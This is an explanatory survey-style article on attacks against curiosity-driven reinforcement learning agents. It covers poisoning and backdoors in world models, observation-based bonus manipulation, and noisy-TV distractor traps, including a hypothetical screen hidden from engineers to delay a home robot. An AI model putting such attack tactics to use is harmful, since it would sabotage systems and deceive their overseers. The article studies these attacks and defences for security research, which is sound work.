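# Security and privacy of self-supervised and curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agents

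## What do these agents learn from, and where can an attacker reach them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. A designer usually supplies a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing, and training changes the agent's behaviour to raise that number. Engineers have applied the method to games, driving, robots and medical dosing. The reward is often the hard part, because writing a good one takes skill and in many tasks rewards arrive so rarely that the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

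Self-supervised and curiosity-driven agents get around this by computing training signals from their own observations. A self-supervised objective is a training target made from the data itself, such as the next camera frame, without human labels. Curiosity here means any reward that an agent gives itself for encountering what it cannot yet predict or has seldom seen. Both methods create a security risk because anyone who can influence what the agent observes can also influence what it learns. They also raise privacy concerns because the observations often come from real homes and streets, and a trained agent may reveal something about the people in them.

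### The basic loop

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, for instance a camera image. The state $s_t$ is the full situation of the world, which the observation may show only in part (a camera does not see behind a door). The agent picks an action $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a rule that gives each action a probability, and the world answers with a new observation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted return,

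$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now.

Accounts differ on where the reward $r_t$ comes from. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023), in a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, describe it as a signal that the agent receives from the environment. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent computes it internally by comparing its internal state with its goal. The distinction usually matters little, but for security it determines which connection an attacker has to target.

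Curious agents mix the two kinds of reward. In the notation of Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, the agent trains on

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t ,$$

where $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward, which the environment or the designer gives for doing the task, $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the intrinsic part.

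The intrinsic part of the reward can drive behaviour on its own. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments without $e_t$. One version still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. However, when Ali Taïga and colleagues held the learning algorithm and the amount of training fixed, bonus-based methods did no better on five of six hard Atari games than an agent that occasionally takes a random action, and they typically hurt performance on the easier games. A designer who worries about the attacks below can therefore sometimes drop the bonus and lose little performance.

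### Four signals that an agent makes for itself

**Prediction error.** *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known curiosity method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards an agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions. Raw pixels would be a poor prediction target. An agent rewarded for pixel errors would stare at trees, because nobody can predict where each leaf will be after a gust of wind.

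ICM therefore starts with an encoder $\phi$, a network that turns a raw observation into a short list of numbers, the representation, on which the rest of the agent works. In their experiments the encoder turned four stacked greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels into 288 numbers. Two further networks sit on top of it. The inverse model looks at $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$ and guesses which action led from one to the other. Training it shapes the encoder, which has a reason to keep whatever helps to identify the action and none to keep the leaves. The forward model takes $\phi(s_t)$ and the action $a_t$ and produces a guess $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ at the next representation. Its error is the reward:

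$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

with $\eta$ a scaling constant. As the forward model improves on familiar ground, the reward there fades and the policy moves on. Pathak and colleagues expected the encoder to filter out distractions. It filters by what the agent's actions affect, though, which leaves open the noisy TV, a source of endless unpredictable images, if the agent holds the remote control.

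**Random network distillation.** Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the forecast with a made-up exam. They fill a target network $f$ with random weights and never change it. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects, and the bonus is the remaining error:

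$$i_t = \big\lVert \hat f(o_t;\theta) - f(o_t) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar view. In a toy test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error on unseen ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards lie hundreds of steps apart, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

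One clear advantage of random network distillation (RND) over forecasting is that each observation has a single correct output, with no randomness. This matters because prediction error mixes ignorance that more data can remove (epistemic uncertainty) with randomness that it can't (aleatoric uncertainty). *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives some theoretical support for treating RND error as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the idealised limit of infinitely wide networks, the expected RND error equals the variance among the predictions of an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same data. Real networks have finite width, so this result justifies only rough trust in the RND bonus. It also doesn't rule out that an attacker planted the unfamiliar thing the agent is seeing.

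**Visit counts.** The oldest idea is to count. If the agent has been in state $s$ a total of $n_t(s)$ times, it pays itself

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t(s)}} ,$$

which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice, so agents that work from images need an estimate of the count. Ali Taïga and colleagues set out the usual one. A density model gives the current image a probability $\rho$ before learning from it and a higher probability $\rho'$ afterwards, and the pseudo-count is roughly $1/(\rho'/\rho - 1)$. If one more look raises the probability from 0.010 to 0.011, the image counts as seen about ten times and pays about 0.32. A rare image makes the density model change a lot, so it gets a low count and a high bonus.

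**The loss of an encoder or world model.** A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, write it in two steps. An encoder condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state $z_t$, and the model then gives a probability to each possible next observation and reward. A common way to train such a model is to minimise

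$$L_t(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid z_t, a_t),$$

which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. The agent can use the finished model to compare plans before acting, or to train its policy "in imagination", on sequences that the model generates.

This loss has almost the same form as the curiosity bonus in the 54-environment study, $-\log p(\phi(o_{t+1}) \mid o_t, a_t)$, though it is not itself a reward. In that study, the model is trained to minimize this quantity while the policy is trained to maximize it. Someone who controls $o_{t+1}$ therefore sets both the model's training target and the policy's reward.

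Developers can also train a language model on agreement among its own answers, without an answer key. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward.

### One robot, from test flat to download

Suppose a company builds a robot that tidies homes. Several groups of people could interfere with it, and they differ in what they can access.

The company first has the robot explore furnished test flats with a curiosity bonus and no task. Visitors, cleaners and anyone who controls the television or smart lamps can change what the robot sees, even without access to its software. They can therefore affect which parts of the flat look new to the robot, and so where it spends its time and which recordings it brings back.

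In pretraining, the company pools the recordings with video from the web and trains the encoder and the world model, perhaps starting from downloaded weights. This gives access to people who upload video, data contractors and the supplier of the weights. Interference at this stage is called poisoning, which means changing the data, rewards or environment from which an agent learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, separates data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. The supplier of the weights could poison the model without ever seeing a test flat. If the company then uses its world model to generate synthetic practice runs, a poisoned model can contaminate policies that were never trained on the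 original bad data, as *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants behaviour during training and keeps it hidden until a chosen trigger appears. For example, a contractor could add training recordings in which a yellow sticker always precedes an open front door, then months later put a yellow sticker on a closed one. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. Liu and colleagues describe five phases of a backdoor in a world model. An attacker implants the backdoor, it stays dormant through clean testing, and an ordinary-looking object later activates it. It then causes a false prediction or a wrong action. Finally, the robot may store the outcome as normal experience, which reinforces the backdoor.

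The attacker may not need to change much. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an attack on ordinary agents reached a 100% success rate in the games Frogger and Pacman after poisoning 0.3% of time steps. Its success rate was below 100% in two harder environments, a simulated computer network and a highway-merging task. The attacker could also alter rewards, within the range of the genuine rewards seen so far, which is more access than a contractor who only supplies video would have.

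During adaptation, the robot keeps learning the layout of the buyer's home and the family's habits. At this stage, the family, their guests, other devices in the house and whoever runs the manufacturer's update server all have access to it. The company has far less oversight here than in its own flats, and it cannot easily tell whether a change in the robot's data comes from a guest's mischief or from an ordinary change to the home, such as a redecorated kitchen.

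Once learning stops, the robot is deployed with fixed weights, and the typical attack is evasion, in which the attacker changes what the trained agent observes. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the robot uses a world model as a safety check. A sticker near a glass door corrupts the model's representation of the scene, so the model predicts no obstacle for the next three seconds and the robot drives into the glass. If the robot retrains each night on the day's video, the same sticker also becomes a poisoning attack, because footage of it enters the training data.

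Finally, the company publishes the weights so that others can build on them, which also lets anyone inspect the robot's networks. An outsider might test whether one family's recordings were in the training data (membership inference). The company could have limited this risk by training with differential privacy, which bounds how much one person's data can change the result. Other developers who use the weights inherit whatever they contain, including any backdoor.

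Publishing an agent's weights also changes what an attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can see the victim's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access can see only its behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues add a gray-box range in between, which includes, for instance, an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. Knowing about an agent is separate from being able to reach it. A researcher with the published weights may have no way into any particular living room, while a guest can put a sticker there without knowing anything about the agent. A guest who has practised on the downloaded weights is more dangerous than either. An attacker who also knows which defences the company has installed and designs the attack around them is usually called an adaptive attacker. Testing a defence only against fixed attacks gives little evidence that it will stop an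 adaptive one.

Wang and colleagues propose reporting the deepest effect that an attack experiment demonstrates. From shallowest to deepest, the effects are a change inside the model, changed predictions, changed plans, changed actions, real harm, and damage that survives an update. For example, an attacker whose sticker distorts a robot's predicted images but doesn't change its path has not taken control of the robot.

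### Locking the reward does not fix it

Earlier surveys treat attacks on the reward as a separate category. Lei and colleagues sort attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the environment or the reward, and their example of a reward attack is an adversary who flips a +1 to a −1. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates attacks on states, actions, rewards and models. Under this classification, protecting the reward code against changes, encrypting the link that carries the reward and logging every value should stop reward attacks.

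Securing the reward channel may not protect a curious agent. The agent's bonus is computed from its observations, so an attacker who changes the observations changes the bonus without breaking any of the protections on that channel. The program still applies the right formula to an input the attacker chose, and delivers the result unaltered.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with the information that goes into it. They worry about an agent that interferes with its own reward, but the distinction also applies to outside attackers. Curiosity-driven agents differ from ordinary ones partly in degree, because extrinsic rewards often depend on sensors too, and someone can fool a sensor. But the designer of a tidying robot could take the task reward from a separate,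 guarded instrument, such as a scale under the laundry basket. A curiosity bonus for unfamiliar views has to depend on the views themselves, so the designer can't protect it this way.

An attacker can also manipulate what the agent has already seen. The bonus depends on networks or counts that the agent updates from earlier observations, so showing the robot something often enough lowers the bonus for it. A person who wanted the robot to leave the study unexplored could, in principle, show it pictures of the study first. An attacker could also exploit how the bonus is scaled. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much intrinsic returns vary, to keep rewards on a consistent scale. Making one corner of the flat produce very large bonuses would raise that estimate and shrink the bonus everywhere else. Both attacks are inferred from the formulas,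 not from experiments.

The closest experiment, *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), used ordinary reinforcement learning agents. The attacker could only append a message to the victim's observation, like an advertiser who rents a digital billboard beside a road where cars are learning to drive. The attacker could not hide any of the original observation, change the physics or the rewards, see the victim's actions or read its weights. The message also had to be a fixed function of the current state throughout training.

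Lu and colleagues searched for harmful message rules with two nested loops. The inner loop trained a victim from scratch under a candidate rule, and the outer loop scored the result and used the scores to evolve better rules. On Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task, the search required training about 8.4 million victims. The resulting rules could make victims learn worse or better, depending on the attacker's goal. In another task, a simulated arm learned to reach for a blue circle. The attacker used messages during training to plant a backdoor without changing any rewards, then sent messages at test time that made the arm reach for a yellow circle instead.

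This evidence is limited because the tasks are small and the attacker needs a simulator good enough to practise on millions of copies of the victim. Lu and colleagues also prove that the attack cannot affect an agent that stores its policy in a lookup table (given a neutral starting point), so the attack depends entirely on how neural networks generalise from one input to another.

Curious agents look more vulnerable because their reward can depend on the message. Lu and colleagues assume that it doesn't: $R(s,m,a) = R(s,m',a)$ for any two messages $m$ and $m'$. An RND bonus violates this assumption because its target network takes the whole observation as input, including the message. Even the lookup-table agent would lose its protection if it earned a count bonus and the attacker could vary the message between visits, which Lu and colleagues forbid. Each pairing of a place with a new message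 would count as a first visit, so the bonus would stay at 1 instead of falling. This is an inference from the definitions, since Lu and colleagues attacked no curious agents.

The known limits on ordinary reward poisoning do not obviously protect these agents either. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) shows that in some tasks any successful attack needs a budget that grows in proportion to the length of the run, but that budget measures only direct changes to the reward. An attacker can change a curiosity bonus indirectly, for example by moving a lamp that the agent sees, so the result may not apply.

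The access an attacker needs, and the damage that could follow, depend on the signal:

| Signal | Access that could suffice | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-model error (ICM) | Control over what the sensors show after the agent acts | The agent lingers where the attacker wants and collects lopsided data |
| RND error | Placing unfamiliar things in view, or making a view familiar beforehand | The agent chases planted novelty or ignores a real part of its surroundings |
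| Visit count | Changing how known places look | The agent searches the same rooms again and misses others |
| Encoder or world-model loss | Contributing recordings, or supplying pretrained weights | The agent misreads the scene or plans from false predictions, perhaps only when a trigger appears |
| Agreement among a language model's answers | Choosing or altering the training questions | The model becomes surer of a wrong answer that its samples share |

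## Can an attacker trap an agent through its curiosity?

An agent that earns a bonus for surprise can get stuck in front of something it can never learn to predict. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces this fault to a curiosity method from 1991, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls exploration around such distractors an open problem. Most people who study the problem want agents that explore well, so they treat the distractor as a nuisance, but an attacker could use one to trap an agent deliberately.

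### Why the bonus never runs out

Suppose one of the robot's test flats has a television that jumps at random among 30 equally likely pictures, and the robot's bonus is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that its forward model assigned to the next observation. At first the whole flat is surprising, and the robot wanders everywhere. After some training, the model assigns probability 0.99 to the view that follows a step down the corridor, so that step gives a bonus of only $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01. The model also learns that each picture turns up one time in thirty, but it can't predict the pictures any better than that, so every change of picture still gives a bonus of $\log 30$, or about 3.4. Training pushes the policy towards the largest bonus, and the television's is now over 300 times the corridor's.

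The average bonus for an action splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(o')\big] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of the next observation $o'$ and $p_\theta$ is the model's. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model is from the truth, and it can shrink to zero as the model learns. The entropy $H$ measures how random the outcome really is, and training can't reduce it. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, point out that prediction-error bonuses therefore settle at the entropy instead of at zero, even with unlimited experience. ICM's squared error has the same problem. The best single guess at a random picture is the average of all the pictures, which matches none of them.

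The pictures don't need to be truly random. Burda and colleagues note in the 54-environment study that a model that is too small, or sees too little of its surroundings, has the same trouble predicting events that follow strict rules. A scrambled video on a month-long loop would probably trap an agent as well as static.

Burda and colleagues had not run into the problem in their games, so they built a simulated maze where it would occur. The maze had nine rooms, with the agent starting in the first and a reward of +1 in the ninth, the farthest away. The agent could step forward, turn 15 degrees either way or stand still. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, and learning slowed drastically. Some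 agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training, so the television in this maze delayed them but did not trap them permanently.

### Noise that the agent can summon

The remote control matters in that experiment because pressing its button produces static, which raises the bonus for that action. Static from a faulty camera raises the bonus by about the same amount whatever the agent does, so in principle it doesn't change how the actions rank.

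Jarrett and colleagues compared the two cases in a small grid maze. Their agents had no task reward, saw only the 5 by 5 squares around them, and made progress by touching four markers, each behind a block. One agent used *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022), in which a single prediction loss both trains the world model and serves as the policy's bonus. Without noise, it reached all four markers. When the blocks drifted at random, it got little further than the second marker. It did worse still when a layer of random pixels covered a random quarter of the frames. Constant static can therefore do more harm than the simple argument suggests, because strong noise can drown out the smaller surprises that would have guided exploration. In the last version, the pixels appeared only when the agent chose to stand still, and it stood still endlessly.

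The encoder that Pathak and colleagues designed for ICM should filter out static, because static doesn't help to identify the agent's action. This protection fails if the agent has a remote control that changes the picture. A changed picture is then good evidence that the agent pressed a button. Training therefore encourages the encoder to represent the television, and the forward model has to predict what it will show.

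The 30-picture television should hold an RND agent only briefly, because RND doesn't forecast the next observation. Its predictor can learn the right output for all thirty pictures, and the bonus then fades even though the order of the pictures remains unpredictable. With fresh static, the bonus may not fade, because every frame is new to the predictor. *Curiosity-Critic* tested RND in a world where half of the places gave unpredictable observations. RND failed in the same way as plain prediction error when it received the television's pixels. It avoided that trap when it received only the agent's state, but late in training the agent still spent about 47% of its time in the random half, because a count-like bonus rewards visits to rarely visited places whether or not the agent can learn anything there.

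An attacker would therefore need to choose a distractor that suits the agent's curiosity bonus. A few clips played in random order might trap an ICM agent for a long time, but trapping an RND agent would require a steady supply of new images.

### What a screen is worth

A small calculation shows how little bonus it takes. Let a screen produce a prediction error of 1 at every step, for ever. With bonus weight $b$ and discount factor 0.99, watching it is worth

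$$b + 0.99\,b + 0.99^2\,b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-0.99} = 100\,b .$$

A single task reward of 1 that the agent reaches after 50 steps is worth $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. The screen is worth more if $b$ is above about 0.006, because $100b$ then exceeds 0.61.

This leaves out a good deal. The agent is already standing at the screen, the task pays once, and the agent can't finish the task and then come back to watch. Changing these assumptions moves the threshold, though not by much:

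| Situation | The screen wins when $b$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.006 |
| The screen is 20 steps away | 0.007 |
| After the task, the agent can walk 50 steps back to the screen | 0.010 |
| The agent can earn the task reward every 50 steps | 0.015 |

Burda and colleagues used an untuned bonus weight of 0.01 in a side experiment on five Atari games with rare rewards, and Guo and colleagues used 0.1 on Atari. These weights aren't directly comparable to the thresholds, because both groups rescale the bonus and a real screen won't produce an error of exactly 1. The comparison depends on the weight multiplied by the rescaled error. Still, nothing suggests that ordinary settings are safely below the thresholds.

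The calculation also assumes that the agent has already learned the value of both options. Until it first finds the task reward, it has no basis for predicting the 0.61, and the only alternatives to the screen are other sources of novelty. Early on, an unexplored room may give more reward per step than the screen, which may be how some agents in the nine-room maze eventually got past the television. A screen should do the most damage if the agent meets it after the easy novelty has faded and before it has found the goal.

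### Traps that researchers have measured

Randomness already present in a game can stall a curiosity-driven agent, even if nobody has planted a distractor. In Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player robs banks while avoiding the police, banks reappear at random and bomb explosions are unpredictable. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore keep earning its bonus by entering and leaving mazes and dropping bombs. Jarrett and colleagues trained BYOL-Explore on the game for 3 million learner steps, both on the bonus alone and with the game's rewards added, with three runs per setting. Its progress stalled almost immediately in both cases. Guo and colleagues had earlier reported near-superhuman average scores for the same method on ten other Atari games, chosen because they are hard to explore, but those games are mostly close to deterministic. A version of the agent with a noise-resistant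 bonus scored far higher on Bank Heist, so the game's difficulty doesn't explain the failure.

Randomness in the agent's own controls can have the same effect. Jarrett and colleagues also tested agents with "sticky actions", a standard test in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Montezuma's Revenge is otherwise largely deterministic, but with sticky actions BYOL-Explore stopped discovering rooms almost immediately when it trained on the bonus alone, and did only slightly better when the game's rewards were added. By analogy, a slippery floor or an unreliable motor might trap a robot even if there is no screen.

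Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured where a distracted agent spends its time. They used a maze of four rooms, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. In the bottom left room, one extra number in the agent's observation took a random value at every step. The agent couldn't influence the number, but it could choose whether to be in the room. They compared two agents:

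- One combined RND with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. It weighted the task reward at 2 and the bonus at 1, and trained for 300,000 steps.
- The other, SGCRL, was goal-conditioned, meaning that it acts to reach a specified target. It has no novelty bonus and heads for places whose learned representation resembles that of the goal.

The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as SGCRL did, and this continued after it had found the goal. Yet its success rate, which was 90% in the quiet maze, fell by only about 11%. SGCRL's success rate was 98% in the quiet maze and fell by about 8%.

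The time comparison is between two different agents, so it doesn't show how much longer the RND agent stayed than it would have in a quiet room. Coverage gives a little more evidence, which Bastankhah and colleagues measured by dividing the maze into cells and counting how many each agent visited. In the quiet maze, SGCRL covered 90% and the RND agent 82%. With the noise on, each random value counted as a different cell, and the RND agent covered 91% while SGCRL covered 36%. The reversal suggests that the noise attracted the RND agent, and that the RND agent didn't simply move around more than SGCRL.

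Noise that depends on the agent's actions did more damage in *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added an action-dependent noisy television to three MiniGrid tasks, small grid worlds of rooms, keys and obstacles that change layout every episode. The agents had no task reward, and each method ran with five random seeds. RND and ICM both fell to almost no completed episodes on all three tasks. The distractor had a smaller effect on a button puzzle, where RND kept most of its normal coverage of the possible configurations. Every agent used the same world-model system, so the gap between methods probably comes from the curiosity bonus. The gap between tasks is harder to explain, and it means we can't predict from the MiniGrid result how a household robot would do.

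### When someone places the distractor on purpose

In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) built games that exploit the shortcuts game-playing agents rely on, such as a preference for quick rewards. Each agent they tested fell for several of the games. Curiosity is also a shortcut, since a curious agent treats surprise as a sign that there is something worth learning. Anderson and colleagues wrote that a curiosity reward "in itself makes the AI susceptible to deception" and suggested a game that punishes exploration, but they did not build one for curious agents.

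Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published experiment in which anyone deliberately attacks ICM or RND with a distractor. The evidence comes from random features of existing games that happen to trap agents, and from noise that researchers added to study exploration. The researchers chose where to put that noise, so the mechanism is the one an attacker would use. Nobody has tested an opponent with a particular aim, limited access and the freedom to adjust the distractor until it works.

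The attacker would only need to get the distractor within range of the robot's sensors while the robot is still learning from its bonus. They wouldn't need the weights, the reward code or a login. They might not need the millions of practice runs used in the cheap-talk attack on ordinary agents either, because the noisy television works without any search. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes earlier attacks with similar access. In one, small changes to a maze keep an ordinary agent from learning the best route. In another, an adversary can't alter the victim's observations directly, but acts in their shared environment so that what the victim naturally sees misleads it.

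An attacker could also make a screen more distracting than one the robot meets by accident, by adding a motion sensor that changes the picture whenever the robot turns towards it. The robot's own actions would then trigger the noise, and this kind of noise was the most damaging in Jarrett and colleagues' maze. The attacker could put the screen near the charging dock, so that the robot meets it before anything useful, and switch it off when an engineer visits.

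Of an attacker's possible aims, delay has the best support, based on results in the nine-room maze, Bank Heist and MiniGrid. A competitor or a disgruntled contractor might want only to cause delay.

Luring the robot to a chosen place, such as the top of a staircase or a corner where a thief is waiting, is harder. The four-room result shows that noise can increase the time an agent spends in a room someone else picked, but not that it can bring the agent to an exact spot at an exact time. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced an "enchanting attack" that aims at a designated state, but it uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network, and doesn't require curiosity.

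An agent without a novelty bonus can still be lured. Bastankhah and colleagues took SGCRL, the agent that had coped better with noise, and fixed its representation of one patch of floor to match that of the goal. The agent then visited the patch's room far more often, and it frequently detoured through the patch even in episodes when it reached the real goal. They did this to understand the agent, and they controlled its representations directly, which is much more access than a person with a screen would have.

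A battery-powered robot that wastes steps also wastes energy, but none of these experiments measured power use. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a related tactic in computer security, in which a defender feeds misleading responses to language-model agents that break into networks, to use up their budget or steer them to decoy systems. This tactic doesn't involve a curiosity bonus. Those agents may abandon a path when the responses look implausible, whereas a prediction-error bonus encourages an agent to continue, because implausible responses earn it more reward.

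Biasing the data may be the most serious of these aims for the company in the running example, because it values the recordings more than the robot's score. As Joseph and colleagues point out, the bonus determines which experience the agent collects, and so what its world model learns. In the four-room maze, 250 of the 371 cells existed only because of the random number. If each cell counts once, a dataset that covers 91% of the cells therefore consists largely of variations on one uninformative room. The RND agent's success rate showed little sign of this, so a company that watched only task success could miss the problem and train an encoder and a world model on the recordings.

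A real attack would also probably be weaker than the laboratory versions. Burda and colleagues typically trained on 128 copies of an environment at once, and if a robot's training were similarly spread across many flats, a visitor with one screen would reach only one of them. Regular resets to a starting position would break up long stays, and staff might notice a robot parked in front of a television. Once training ends and the bonus is no longer computed, a new screen gives the agent no reward, although the finished policy could still tend to approach screens.

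Security researchers have so far used curiosity in their own methods more than they have studied attacks on it. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), the attacking agent earns a curiosity bonus for reaching novel states, which helps it find weaknesses in a victim whose workings it can't see. The paper warns that the bonus may distract the attacker from its objective late in training, so curiosity may be a weakness for attackers as well as for their victims.

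Researchers have also trained curious agents for settings that include an opponent. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used ICM to train agents to protect a computer network, with a separate defender for each of two known adversaries, and reported that curiosity nearly doubled one defender's reward. If such a defender kept learning on a live network, an intruder could try to distract it with erratic but harmless activity on one machine while working on another. This scenario is speculative, and the paper doesn't test it.

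A direct test would take fairly little work, since the mazes and agents already exist. The experimenter could give an attacker one screen and a target room, with no access to the agent's weights, and let them choose what the screen shows and when. Running the same agent with a blank screen, and again with random static in a random place, would separate the effect of the attacker's choices from the effect of ordinary noise. The experiment should measure time in the target room and the quality of a world model trained on the collected data, because the four-room maze shows that success rate alone can miss most of the damage.

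## Does noise-resistant curiosity stop a deliberate attacker?

Several groups have redesigned the curiosity bonus so that an agent gets little or no reward for watching noise. The new bonuses mostly work in the groups' own tests, where the distractor was random and stayed the same whatever defence the agent used. None of these groups tested an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker might not need noise, because the new bonuses still reward the agent for anything it can learn, including things that are useless to it.

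### Subtracting the noise

The most direct repair is to predict how noisy an outcome will be and take that amount off the bonus. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the forward model two outputs, a guess $\hat o$ at the next observation and an estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ of how much the outcome varies by chance. The bonus averages the difference over the $D$ numbers in the observation:

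$$i_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big[(o_{t+1,j}-\hat o_{t+1,j})^2 - c\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1,j}\Big],$$

where $c$ sets how much noise to subtract. Take a pixel of static that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best guess is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, and with $c = 1$ the pixel pays nothing once the model has learned this.

The method behind aleatoric mapping agents assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the model can predict its size from what the agent currently sees. In MiniGrid mazes where one button scrambled about half of the agent's view, these agents explored almost as much as they did without the button, while ordinary prediction-error agents explored far less. In Super Mario and Space Invaders, they also beat ICM and RND when a button replaced the game image with random photographs, but ICM and RND did better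 without the button.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the variance estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar places, which a curious agent is supposed to seek out. They also found that game score can be a poor measure of exploration. In Bank Heist, an ICM agent stuck leaving and re-entering mazes scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. Subtracting the noise made the agent cover more of the maze but score lower. The high Bank Heist scores that Jarrett and colleagues reported for their own repair are therefore weak evidence that their agent explored more.

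### Explaining chance afterwards

That repair, BYOL-Hindsight, infers the random part of an outcome after the fact instead of estimating the amount of noise. Jarrett and colleagues compare it to betting on a hidden die. A player who bets on six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed another number. That fully explains the loss to a player who knows the rules, so a player who still can't explain it has something left to learn about the game.

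After each step, a network looks at the old state $x_t$, the action $a_t$ and the outcome $x_{t+1}$, and writes a summary $z_{t+1}$ of what chance contributed. A second network $f$ then tries to reconstruct the outcome with the summary's help. The bonus, averaged over outcomes, is

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\big\lVert x_{t+1} - f(x_t,a_t,z_{t+1})\big\rVert^2 + \log\frac{p(z_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)}{p(z_{t+1})},$$

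with $\lambda$ a weight. The first term is the error that remains even in hindsight. The second penalises the networks for a summary that depends on the state or action. Without it, the summary could simply copy the outcome, and the bonus would vanish everywhere, including in places the agent doesn't understand.

This assumes that a hidden variable independent of the state and action can represent all of the environment's randomness. Jarrett and colleagues point out that such a representation always exists mathematically, but the networks still have to find it. In their grid maze, the agent did as well with noise it could trigger as with no noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, it explored most of the rooms with sticky actions, and it matched BYOL-Explore, the version without the fix, when there were no sticky actions. It also outperformed BYOL-Explore in most of ten hard Atari games with sticky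 actions, though with only one run per game.

### Paying for improvement

A model can't get better at predicting static, so another approach is to pay for improvement instead of error. Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, uses

$$i_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t ,$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the forward model's mean squared error and $g$ is a second network that predicts the log error of the model's previous version. On static, both terms settle at the same value and cancel. The supporting theory assumes independent Gaussian noise of constant size. Under that and a few other conditions, the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

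The paper compares several bonuses on a version of MountainCar, a task in which a car moves through a valley. An extra control freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions of positions and speeds that each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
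| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least, but its results with noise varied a lot between runs (standard deviation of 14.6 points), so its lead over the ensemble is uncertain. Aleatoric mapping did poorly, which suggests that its success in MiniGrid doesn't carry over to every task.

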